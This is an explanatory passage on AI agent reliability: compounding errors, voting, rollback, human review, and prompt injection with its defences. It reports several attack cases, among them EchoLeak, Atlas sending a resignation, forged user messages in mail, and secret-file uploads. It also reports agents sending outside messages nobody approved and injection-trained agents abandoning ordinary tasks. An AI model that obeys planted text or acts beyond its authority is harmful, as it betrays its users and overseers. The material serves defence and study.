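After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the average loss across 19 models was 50%. The three strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost 25% on average. Results varied greatly by field. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved everything, but even the best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored at least 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

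About 80% of the loss came from critical failures rather than from many small errors. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a drop of at least ten points in a single round trip. The models often made several round trips almost perfectly and then ruined a large part of the document in one.

Each edit took place in a new session, so the model never saw its earlier replies or instructions. The damage remained in the document from one edit to the next, so deleting the chat history would not have prevented it. Some later edits became impossible because the content they referred to had disappeared.

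Longer documents and unneeded files also did more harm as the number of edits grew. Each extra 1,000 tokens in a document lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7% after two edits and 3.6% after 20. Removing related files that the models didn't need raised its score by less than half a point after two edits and by about six points after 20. A test of only one or two edits would have missed most of both effects.

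The paper attracted enough attention that Microsoft published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Microsoft describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. The benchmark did not measure whether users got what they wanted or whether the model completed a job. Giving the models tools to edit files and run code did not help, but Microsoft warns that these tools were much simpler than those in commercial products. It says current products can reduce the damage through checks and specialised tools, but gives no figures. The 25% therefore measures what models do to documents when nobody checks, and a company's own system may do better.

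The study also offers evidence on the hazard rate. Laban and colleagues report what share of runs had suffered at least one critical failure by various points. From these shares one can calculate the chance that a run with no critical failure so far has its first in the next round trip:

| Edits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6.5% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| 3–6 | 5.4% | 8.0% | 9.9% |
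| 7–10 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 9.3% |
| 11–14 | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 15–20 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 4.7% |

The hazard falls, as Hamilton also found in METR's data, even though the documents keep getting worse. One likely reason is that fragile documents fail early, so those that remain are sturdier, such as Python files. Another is that most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so later round trips often repeated an edit the model had already made without failing.

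### Does success fall faster than independent errors predict?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the falling hazard. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs with two kinds of scaffold. With the simpler scaffold, average success was:

| Time a person would need | Average success rate |
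|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues claim that as tasks get longer, success rates fall faster than they would if errors were independent. They treat a task of 30–120 minutes as four times as long as a short one, so they predict its success rate by raising the short-task rate to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the predicted rate for longer ones was 33%, but it completed only 22.2% of them. The researchers say the gap arises because agents tend to persist in a mistake once they have made it.

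Their own results don't support the claim for most models. Applying the same rule to all ten shows that eight did better than predicted on tasks of 30–120 minutes, although several of the differences are within the margin of error. Mistral 24B was predicted to complete about 30% of these tasks but completed 62.6%. The claim has slightly more support for tasks of 5–30 minutes, where the rule is to square the short-task rate. Six models did worse than predicted on these tasks, but only three of them by more than the margin of error in their results on them. On average, success dropped quickly at first and then levelled off as tasks got longer.

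The factor of four is also doubtful. A 30-minute task is at least six times as long as a five-minute one. If the hazard were constant per minute of human time, Qwen3 30B would complete at most 19% of the longer tasks. It completed 22.2%, slightly better than predicted.

An agent's failure to recover from mistakes can't by itself push success below what the formula for independent errors predicts, because the formula already assumes that the agent never recovers. Success falls below the prediction only if a first fatal mistake becomes more likely as the task goes on. This could happen if the history gets too long, if later steps are harder, or if mistakes that the agent has repaired remain in the history and lead to others.

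Khanal and colleagues also point to runs that ended before the agent had completed even the first part of the task. With the model GLM-4.5 Air, this happened in 1% of short tasks and 25% of the longest. But an agent that fails this early has had little time to accumulate errors, so the longest tasks may simply have been harder from the start. The researchers also stopped runs that used too many steps or too much text, which would have affected long tasks most.

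Mittal's data contain a clearer case of a fast decline. In one task, an agent had to follow a chain of links, each visible only after the agent had inspected the previous one. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of 87% of eight-link chains. If its errors were independent, it would have reached the end of 76% of 16-link chains, but it did so in only 13%. However, results for individual models were erratic, and one model did better with 16 links than with four.

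### Can both findings be true?

The average hazard can fall even when the risk rises within each task. Suppose again that the refund agent never makes a mistake on half of its requests. On the other half, it has a 10% chance of a fatal mistake at each of the first ten steps and 15% at each step after that. The average hazard at step 1 is 5%. By step 11, only about 35% of the hard requests are still free of mistakes. They make up about a quarter of the remaining runs, so the average hazard has fallen to 3.9%, even though every hard request has become riskier.

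METR's tasks differ greatly in difficulty, which can produce this pattern. The steps in the running-sum task and in Mittal's chains are much more alike, so a rising error rate is easier to see.

Some of the studies also measure different things. Hamilton's hazard measures the chance that a run still succeeding will fail. Mittal found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, but these figures include steps taken after a run had gone wrong. Self-conditioning would lower accuracy in the last third even if the chance of a first mistake never changed.

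How task length is measured also matters. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45–60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15–25. On a scale that gives partial credit, average scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document work. A curve of performance against human time can therefore look flat because some of the long tasks took the agent few steps.

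The choice of models probably explains less of the difference in results. Serval and Sinha and colleagues found the strongest effects in models that answered without reasoning, and Khanal and colleagues switched reasoning off for the Qwen3 model in their main example. The lack of reasoning may have made errors accumulate faster, but Hamilton found a falling hazard in every model he tested, including weak early ones.

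These explanations show that the findings can all be true, but not how much each explanation contributes. To find out, researchers would have to run current reasoning models on realistic tasks of similar difficulty and record when the agent makes its first fatal mistake and whether it had already made and repaired others. None of these studies did all of that. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that no theory can yet predict how agents deteriorate.

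## Can errors be caught before they add up?

Engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts by detecting and correcting errors before anything else depends on them. A computer's memory occasionally flips single bits, but programs can treat it as perfect if the hardware stores extra bits that reveal these errors. The simplest method is repetition. If a line garbles 1% of the bits it carries, sending each bit three times and taking the majority lowers the error rate to about 0.03%, provided the errors in the three copies are independent.

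### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models. The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier research, leading models that had to produce the whole solution usually managed five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

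The researchers' system, MAKER, works as follows:

1. A program asks the model for a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for choosing the move, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model replies with its move and the position that results.
3. The program discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The program collects more replies until one answer has k more votes than any other.
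5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

The program doesn't try to repair malformed replies, because they often come from confused reasoning. Long replies are also a warning sign. About 10% of the model's replies over roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. The chance that the right answer wins is

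p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a perfect run. For 1,048,575 steps at 99% accuracy per step, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

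Each additional vote adds only about one call per step and makes a wrong move about 99 times less likely, so the required lead grows very slowly as tasks get longer.

Voting is practical only if the steps are small. At 99% accuracy per move, a model that had to give 1,000 moves in one reply would get them all right about once in 23,000 replies, so getting two matching correct replies would take a very long time.

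For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. It was accurate enough that requiring a three-vote lead gave at least a 95% chance of success, and it cost less than the stronger reasoning models they considered. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

### What voting requires

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers gave the model the strategy, and a short conventional program could solve the puzzle. They acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known procedure, separately from whether they can devise one. They also tried a version in which models divide up the task themselves, but only on multiplication. With enough votes, this version solved every problem with five-digit numbers and reached 95% with six-digit numbers.

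Voting also fails if a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If voting continues until one answer is three votes ahead, the right answer wins 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten votes lowers that to 2%.

Even a model with high average accuracy can have a few steps that it usually gets wrong. Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, especially when the researchers accepted long or badly formatted replies. Discarding those replies removed some of the shared errors, but one step still took 18 votes to settle because the model repeatedly mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. If it had made that mistake most of the time, the run would have failed no matter how many votes ahead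 the researchers required the winning answer to be. They suggest rewording the prompt between samples, or using different models, so that the same mistake is less likely to recur.

The refund agent meets some of these conditions. The travel company could fix the order of the work in advance, so that the agent always finds the booking, reads the fare rule, calculates the amount and then pays. If voting worked on all 20 steps, requiring a lead of two votes would raise the agent's success rate from 82% to 99.8% for about twice as many calls. But if one step in 1,000 depends on a fare rule that the model consistently misreads, about 2% of requests will still go wrong, however many votes the program collects. Replies to customers are harder to vote on because two good replies rarely match word for word, so another model would have to judge whether they mean the same thing. The program would also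 have to finish voting on a payment before making it, or it could pay a separate refund for each sample.

A software project meets fewer of the conditions. A programmer looking for a bug often can't know the next step until seeing the result of the last one, and many different pieces of code can be correct. However, automated tests can run the code and check what it does, even if no two attempts agree.

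### Do fresh agents bring back the early risk?

Dividing a long task among many short calls seems to conflict with Hamilton's finding that the hazard falls as a task goes on. If agents are most likely to fail early, giving each piece to a fresh agent repeats the riskiest part every time. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, whose hazard falls as in the earlier Weibull example, would complete 35% of 24-hour tasks and 86% of one-hour tasks. If 24 fresh agents each did one hour of the long task, all of them would succeed only 2% of the time.

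This objection assumes that the hazard falls because the agent learns about the task as it works. If the hazard falls instead because some tasks are easier than others, the pieces of an easy task are also easy for a fresh agent. Dividing the work then does no harm, as long as each agent gets the information it needs.

Checking the work changes the result in either case. The next table assumes that the objection is right, that a check catches 90% of failures without rejecting any good work, and that the agents redo whatever fails the check. It measures work by how long a person would take to do it.

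| Method | Chance of a correct result | Average work done |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no check | 35% | 24 hours |
| 24 agents, no check | 2% | 24 hours |
| 24 agents, check after each hour | 67% | 28 hours |
| One agent, check at the end | 84% | 58 hours |
| 24 agents, both checks | 95% | 39 hours |

Hourly checks save a lot of work because a detected failure wastes one hour of work instead of 24. But the failures they miss add up over the 24 pieces. The 24 agents would always succeed if the check caught every failure, but they would do worse than one agent without any check if it caught fewer than about three-quarters. So the objection is serious only when checks are weak. MAKER starts afresh a million times, but its measured accuracy per step already includes any risk this adds, and voting then corrects most of the errors.

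The table overstates how much retries help, because it gives every new attempt the same chance of success as the first. In METR's tests, GPT-5 failed some tasks on every run, and another attempt at such a task would probably fail too.

### Tests, checkpoints and rollback

Software developers already have a routine for catching and undoing mistakes. They save the project's state as a checkpoint, let the agent make a change and run automatic tests. If the tests pass, the new state becomes the next checkpoint, and if they fail, the developers restore the old one (a rollback). Restoring the agent's history along with the files also removes the old mistakes that make new ones more likely, though the agent may need a short note on what failed.

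Rollback depends on detecting the mistake. Suppose an agent loses several entries while splitting a ledger into separate files, as models did with documents in the study by Laban and colleagues. Without a check, the damaged files become the next checkpoint. A program that compares total expenses before and after the split would probably catch the missing entries, but it would miss a hotel bill filed under meals.

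Few other jobs have tests as good as those for software. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 development teams and a survey of other developers covering 86 deployed systems. Coding agents were a rare case in which compiling the code and running tests gave quick feedback. Developers of an insurance agent, by contrast, might learn of a mistake only when it caused a financial loss or delayed a patient's approval. Of the 31 systems whose developers described their checks, 74% were checked by people, 52% by another model and 42% by fixed rules.

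Fixed rules could still help the refund agent. A program can block any refund that exceeds the price paid or goes to a card other than the one used to pay. It can't easily check whether a customer's medical letter meets the conditions for an exception, so a model or a person has to judge that.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Rollback can restore files, but it can't take back a message that a customer has read. The website jc-aiwiki, which summarises Anthropic's research on how people use agents, gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. The travel company can ask for a mistaken refund back, but may not get it. jc-aiwiki also reports that 80% of tool calls through Anthropic's public API had some kind of safeguard.

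The best place for a strict check is just before an irreversible action, while the agent can still redo its work. If the refund agent gets 82% of requests right, it makes about 90 mistakes in 500 requests. A check before payment that catches 90% of mistakes, with a new attempt after each rejection, would leave about 11. The company also has to check messages that make promises, since wrong advice alone made Air Canada liable.

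Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed limit what an agent can do. One agent investigates faults in a running system but can only write reports for engineers. Some agents can make changes, but they work in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system, and their changes reach the real system only after passing automatic checks. Agents that deal with outside customers often follow a fixed sequence of actions and need a person's approval at critical points. These limits reduce the harm from errors but don't make the model more accurate, and they rule out some of the work the agent could have done.

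### How often people step in

People remain the most common check. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent completes ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time and five steps about 95% of the time. Frequent intervention keeps errors from adding up, but a person would have to step in at least once during a 20-step refund.

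In 16 of the 20 cases covered by interviews, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. The teams also often planned a role for people. Some used a second model to score each answer, sent the doubtful ones to experts and had people check a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal mistakes that both models were confident about.

These figures describe agents in 2025, and only 60 developers answered the question about steps. Many came from the researchers' professional networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Pan and colleagues advise reading the results as evidence of how developers work rather than as fixed percentages for the whole industry. Agents may well run longer between interventions now.

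In September 2026, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. The agent might have completed some of these tasks without help, since a researcher may step in to add a preference or save time.

The agents' unaided success rate on such tasks rose between March and October. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Some of the researchers also complained of low-quality output that needed close review before they could use it at larger scale.

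### What review costs

Review takes longer when the agent succeeds less often, because reviewers also have to read the failed attempts. Suppose reviewing one attempt takes a fraction r of the time a person would need to do the task, and a fraction s of attempts are correct. If the agent tries again after every rejection and reviewers make no mistakes, they spend on average r/s of the time the task would take by hand on each accepted result.

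A ten-minute refund takes two minutes to review, so r is 20%. If 82% of attempts are correct, staff spend about 2.4 minutes reviewing for each accepted refund. For a 24-hour task with the same r and a 35% success rate, they spend nearly 14 hours reviewing for each accepted result. If the success rate fell below 20%, reviewing the agent's attempts would take longer than doing the job themselves. Cheaper models wouldn't change this, because people do the reviewing.

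### Approval fatigue

The calculation assumes attentive reviewers, but people who approve one harmless action after another tend to stop looking closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Approval is not oversight*, by the software vendor Unless, gives figures from Anthropic's announcement that Claude Code would approve actions automatically by default, with a program screening them for danger. Users had been approving 97% of the requests they saw, though most of those requests may have been safe. But in a trial with 1,053 paid testers, people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automatic check caught 89%.

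The check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked six that the check would have allowed. If all these figures describe the same set of commands, there were about 1,050 dangerous ones, roughly one per tester. The check caught about 940 of them, and also requiring a person's approval would have stopped six more. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its new default is safe, and paid testers may care less about the outcome than people working on their own projects. Even so, the gap is large enough that a click on "approve" can't be taken as proof that somebody examined the action.

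Experienced users let Claude Code act without individual approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupt it. Anthropic cautions that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the shift away from it may be users changing the settings to suit themselves. The figures also don't show how many mistakes users missed.

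Watching an agent and interrupting it works for a programmer who can undo the last change, but it is less useful to the travel company, because the agent may have paid the money before anybody notices a problem. The company would do better to require staff approval only before each payment. Staff would then make 500 decisions a day, rather than the 10,000 needed to approve every step. Automatic rules could approve the simplest refunds, leaving staff with fewer to check. The company could test whether staff are really checking the rest by adding some deliberately wrong refunds to the queue and counting how many they reject.

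## Why can an agent not reliably tell instructions from data?

An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent go wrong, by placing text in its input so that the agent takes it as an instruction. For example, a message to the refund agent might contain an ordinary request followed by a passage addressed to the agent and worded as if the travel company had written it. If the agent treats the passage as company policy, it may pay a refund that the fare rules exclude or reveal another passenger's booking.

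### Direct and indirect injection

The programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was supposed to translate a text but followed instructions in the text instead.

In a direct injection, the attacker is the person using the model and types the text into the prompt. In an indirect injection, the text is in something the agent reads while working. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on screening job applications, credits the indirect form to Greshake and colleagues, who described it in 2023.

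A customer who types the planted passage into a chat with the refund agent is making a direct attack. The attack is indirect if an employee asks the agent to work through a backlog of mail and one of the messages contains the passage. The passage could even be in a hotel's letter that an honest customer forwarded. An indirect attacker needs no access to the agent, only a way to put text where the agent will read it, and the victim may be the person the agent is working for.

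EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what an indirect attack could do to a widely used product. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail and documents. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email that made Copilot pass confidential data to the outsider. The employee didn't have to click on anything, only to later ask Copilot a question for which it retrieved the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It disclosed the flaw in June 2025 and said it knew of no affected customers. The repair fixed this flaw, but Copilot still has to read mail from outsiders to do its job.

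### One sequence of tokens

The scaffold assembles the refund agent's prompt and uses special tokens to mark which part is the company's instructions, which is the customer's message and which is the result of a tool call. The model receives all of this as one sequence, and the markers are just more tokens in it. Developers train models to give the company's instructions priority over a user's, and to use tool results as information without obeying instructions in them. The model learns this boundary from examples, and nothing in the software enforces it.

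Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how well models learn the boundary. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for different roles, such as user and tool, and recorded the model's internal activity. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from that activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could only learn the markers' effect on the model.

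The researchers next applied the classifier to 200 real conversations in each of four open models. When they put the users' messages inside the markers for tool results, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76–88% that the messages came from the user, and never more than 20% that they came from a tool. The models seem to identify the speaker mainly by how the text sounds, even when the marker contradicts it.

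This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model's internal activity least resembled its response to a user, and 70% of the time when the resemblance was strongest. The texts that caused the most confusion simply claimed that the command came from the user.

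Position also matters. The later a passage appeared in the prompt, the less the model represented it as part of the developer's instructions, and repeating the correct markers made no difference. If the travel company's policy is long, the model may treat its last pages as less authoritative than its first.

A model can also resist an attack because the text matches a familiar pattern from training, without identifying who wrote it. Ye and colleagues think current defences work mostly this way, which would explain why they fail against new wording. They measured models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to the largest models.

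### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't work

Within days of Willison's first post, Hackaday (2022) compared prompt injection to SQL injection, a similar problem that programmers had dealt with before. SQL is the language that many programs use to query databases. Suppose the travel company's website has a field for the booking number, and a careless programmer inserts whatever the customer types into an SQL command. A customer who types code instead of a number can change the command, and might get a list of every booking.

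The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the database the command with an empty slot for the booking number. The database works out the structure of the command without using what the customer typed, and treats the contents of the slot only as a value to search for. If a customer types code, the database searches for a booking whose number matches that text and finds none.

This works because SQL has a fixed grammar and the database only has to compare the value with its stored numbers. The refund agent, however, has to interpret the customer's message to find out which trip it concerns and what went wrong, and its next tool call depends on the answer. If the message went into a slot that couldn't influence the agent's actions, the agent would be safe from it but couldn't handle the refund. Developers can keep outside text from influencing particular decisions, but only in the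 software around the model.

Willison published *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* four days after naming the attack. In it, he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, NCSC technical director David C called comparing the two attacks dangerous because it leads security staff to expect an equally complete fix. A database handles commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Detecting attacks, training models to ignore them and marking the data are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. He concluded that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never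 be properly mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

David C prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. The refund agent is such a deputy because it can make payments and the customer can't. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. A company that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do that job without a language model. He also warns that prompt injection could repeat the history of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

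OpenAI made a similar admission two weeks later about Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained a model to search for attacks on the agent. In one attack it found, the model placed an email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it.

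Both statements are expert predictions without proof. OpenAI's is somewhat more credible because the company was selling the product whose weakness it described. OpenAI was also more hopeful than the NCSC, and expected that finding and blocking attacks quickly would keep making them harder and more expensive.

### When should an agent do what a document says?

Even an agent that could perfectly identify the author of every sentence would still have to decide which sentences to act on. People have a similar problem with scams. They usually know that a scammer's email came from a stranger, but some still believe it.

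Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The statement isn't an instruction, so a perfect separation of instructions from data would not flag it. The agent needs to know whether the approval is real. A defence that made the agent disregard everything in the email would also make it disregard genuine approvals.

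Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that whether information may appropriately be passed on depends on five things: the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the conditions for passing it on. A patient's test results may go to the patient's doctor but not to an employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker can lie about any of the five, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed, and the agent can check only some of these claims.

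Their impossibility argument follows from this limit on checking. Suppose two customers send the refund agent the same message, saying that a supervisor at the airport agreed to refund a non-refundable ticket. One customer is telling the truth and the other is lying. The company keeps no record of such agreements, and everything else the agent knows about the two cases is identical. The agent must then treat both customers alike. If it pays with probability p, its two error rates are:

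- p, the chance of paying the customer who is lying
- 1 − p, the chance of refusing the customer who is telling the truth

The share of liars the agent pays and the share of honest customers it refuses always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. An agent that pays 10% of the liars, for example, refuses 90% of the honest customers. Neither a better model nor a human clerk could avoid this tradeoff with the same information.

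The theorem covers only cases in which a legitimate situation and an attack look identical to the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it doesn't prove such cases exist in every system. If the airport staff recorded their agreements in the booking system, the agent could look them up and the theorem would no longer apply. The agent could also ask an employee, but it would then be less autonomous. The researchers predict that cases agents can't check will become more common as agents work with less supervision. The theorem also doesn't account for how often attacks happen. If one such claim in 1,000 were false, the company might sensibly pay them all.

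The theorem doesn't apply to the planted passage at the start of this section either. The scaffold has the information needed to reject the passage, namely that it came from the customer, so an agent that obeys it has failed at something that is possible in principle.

Many realistic attacks combine the two problems. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant whose user had asked it only to read mail, for instance to summarize it. A second model, which knew the assistant's instructions, wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a reply, and revised them after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for unrevised emails. Its most common method was to include a forged earlier message from the user. The assistant could have noticed that the forgery was part of somebody else's email, but it could not check whether the user had once written those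 words. The researchers had also told it to act without asking the user, which ruled out the simplest check.

Agents can misjudge their authority even when nobody is attacking. In another test, a colleague emailed to request an internal task that the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and a message to an outside contact, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's figure fell to 12% and the other two models sent none. Part of the problem is therefore that people don't state the limits of an agent's authority, which they can correct without changing the model.

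### Could a different architecture help?

If the problem is that the model receives its input as one undifferentiated sequence, developers could change how they present that input. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says ordinary markers and role labels are useful but not a firm security boundary. It suggests giving each region of the input a type, such as instruction or untrusted document, but cautions that these labels must change the model's behaviour and not be "merely decorative".

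*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) builds this kind of label into the model. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. Normally a token has the same embedding wherever it appears, so the model has to work out from the context whether it belongs to an instruction. ASIDE keeps the normal embedding for tokens in instructions. For tokens in data, it splits the list into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The software decides which tokens to rotate based on where they came from, so an attacker can't change that by writing something different.

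The researchers then trained the models on ordinary examples of instructions and answers that contained no attacks. To measure separation, they put an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the instruction part and ignored it in the data part. Across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with the same models trained with ordinary markers. The models mostly remained about as useful as before.

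ASIDE also made attacks less successful but didn't stop them. On four tests of indirect injection, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% in the best case and from 45% to 36% in the worst. Nearly all of the improvement in the worst case came from two of the six models. On four tests of direct injection, the improvement was clear in two, small in one and absent in the other.

Zverev and colleagues confirmed that the rotation itself made a difference by giving the planted instructions normal embeddings and leaving everything else the same. The model then obeyed them almost twice as often. The type of label also matters, since an earlier method that adds a learned offset to the embeddings of data instead of rotating them brought almost no improvement on average in the indirect tests. The offset marked the data clearly at first, but the distinction weakened as the text passed through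 the model's later layers.

These experiments used small models, single exchanges and existing collections of attacks that had not been adapted to ASIDE. Research continues on larger changes, such as adding learned gates to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of the text. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports better resistance from these gates.

Some researchers argue that no amount of training can make up for a missing boundary. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model represents trusted and untrusted text in the same way. If the two kinds are equally common, even the best possible classifier looking at these representations will misidentify the source with a probability of

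½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two sets of representations differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. At 0.98, the classifier would still be wrong 1% of the time.

Pant and colleagues add that an attacker can phrase the same content in unlimited ways, while training covers only a limited number. They conclude that a model can't be perfectly secure if it processes trusted and untrusted text together without enforced separation and bases its decisions on the result. Their argument shows that training gives no guarantee for wording the model has never seen. But the model may still behave correctly on that wording, so the argument doesn't prove that a successful attack always exists. They also assume that the representations overlap inside the model, which their measurements support but don't prove. In their small test, two models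 refused all five attacks.

The claim doesn't extend to systems that enforce the separation, for example by letting a program outside the model decide whether to call a tool. ASIDE doesn't seem to qualify, although Pant and colleagues count it as an early example of the separation they want. It provides a label that an attacker can't forge, but the model still has to learn what to do with the label, and the attacks that still succeed show that it doesn't always learn this.

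A reliable label would still help with some of the attacks that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe. If the agent could always tell that a message supposedly from its user had arrived inside a stranger's email, it would have good reason to doubt the message. But it couldn't tell from the label whether the airport supervisor had really approved the refund.

The travel company couldn't add such a label itself if it rented a model over the internet. *ResumeShield* notes that the separation methods with the strongest evidence require retraining the model, which only a company with access to the model's inner workings can do.

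## How well do trained models and filters resist injection?

Developers can make an agent more resistant to prompt injection by training the model to ignore commands in the material it reads, or by adding a filter that looks for attacks. Both make attacks less likely to work but do not rule them out, because nothing in the software forces the model to treat that material only as information. Their measured benefits vary enormously, mostly because some testers try much harder than others to break the defence.

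### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers use the term instruction hierarchy for the order of priority they train into a model: the company's instructions, then the user's, and none from documents or tool results. To teach it, they give the model ordinary tasks with a command planted in something it has to read. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe several ways of training on such tasks:

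- Imitation: developers record what the model does with a clean document, then train it to do the same when the document contains a planted command. A defence called StruQ works this way.
- Preference training: the model learns to favour a response that serves the user over one that obeys the planted command. Meta-SecAlign is an example.
- Reinforcement learning: the agent attempts the task itself. It gets a reward of 1 if it completes the user's task without carrying out the planted command, and 0 otherwise.

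Attacking models increasingly write the planted commands, as with OpenAI's Atlas browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the company's newest flagship model against an attacking model called GPT-Red.

This training can make an agent less useful. With a single reward for the whole task, a refund agent that ignores the planted command but then gives up scores 0, the same as one that pays the attacker. The agent may learn to abandon any request that looks odd. He et al. trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in four ways. It completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and between 15% and 30% afterwards.

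AgentDojo is a public benchmark for prompt injection with 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings. Testers can run each task with or without a planted command and report how often the agent completes its work normally, how often it does so under attack, and how often it does what the attacker wanted (the attack success rate). The attack success rate means little without the other two measures, because an agent that refuses everything would score zero.

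### Filters

A filter is usually a separate, smaller model, called a classifier, that labels text or actions as safe or unsafe. It can read a customer's mail before the agent does, or check what the agent produces. If it labels something unsafe, the software blocks it. The travel company could add a filter to a rented model, which it couldn't retrain itself.

Every filter has to trade missed attacks against false alarms. Suppose the company gets 500 messages a day, one in 1,000 is an attack, and the filter catches 90% of attacks but also blocks 1% of honest messages. The filter would stop about one attack every two days and block about five honest messages every day.

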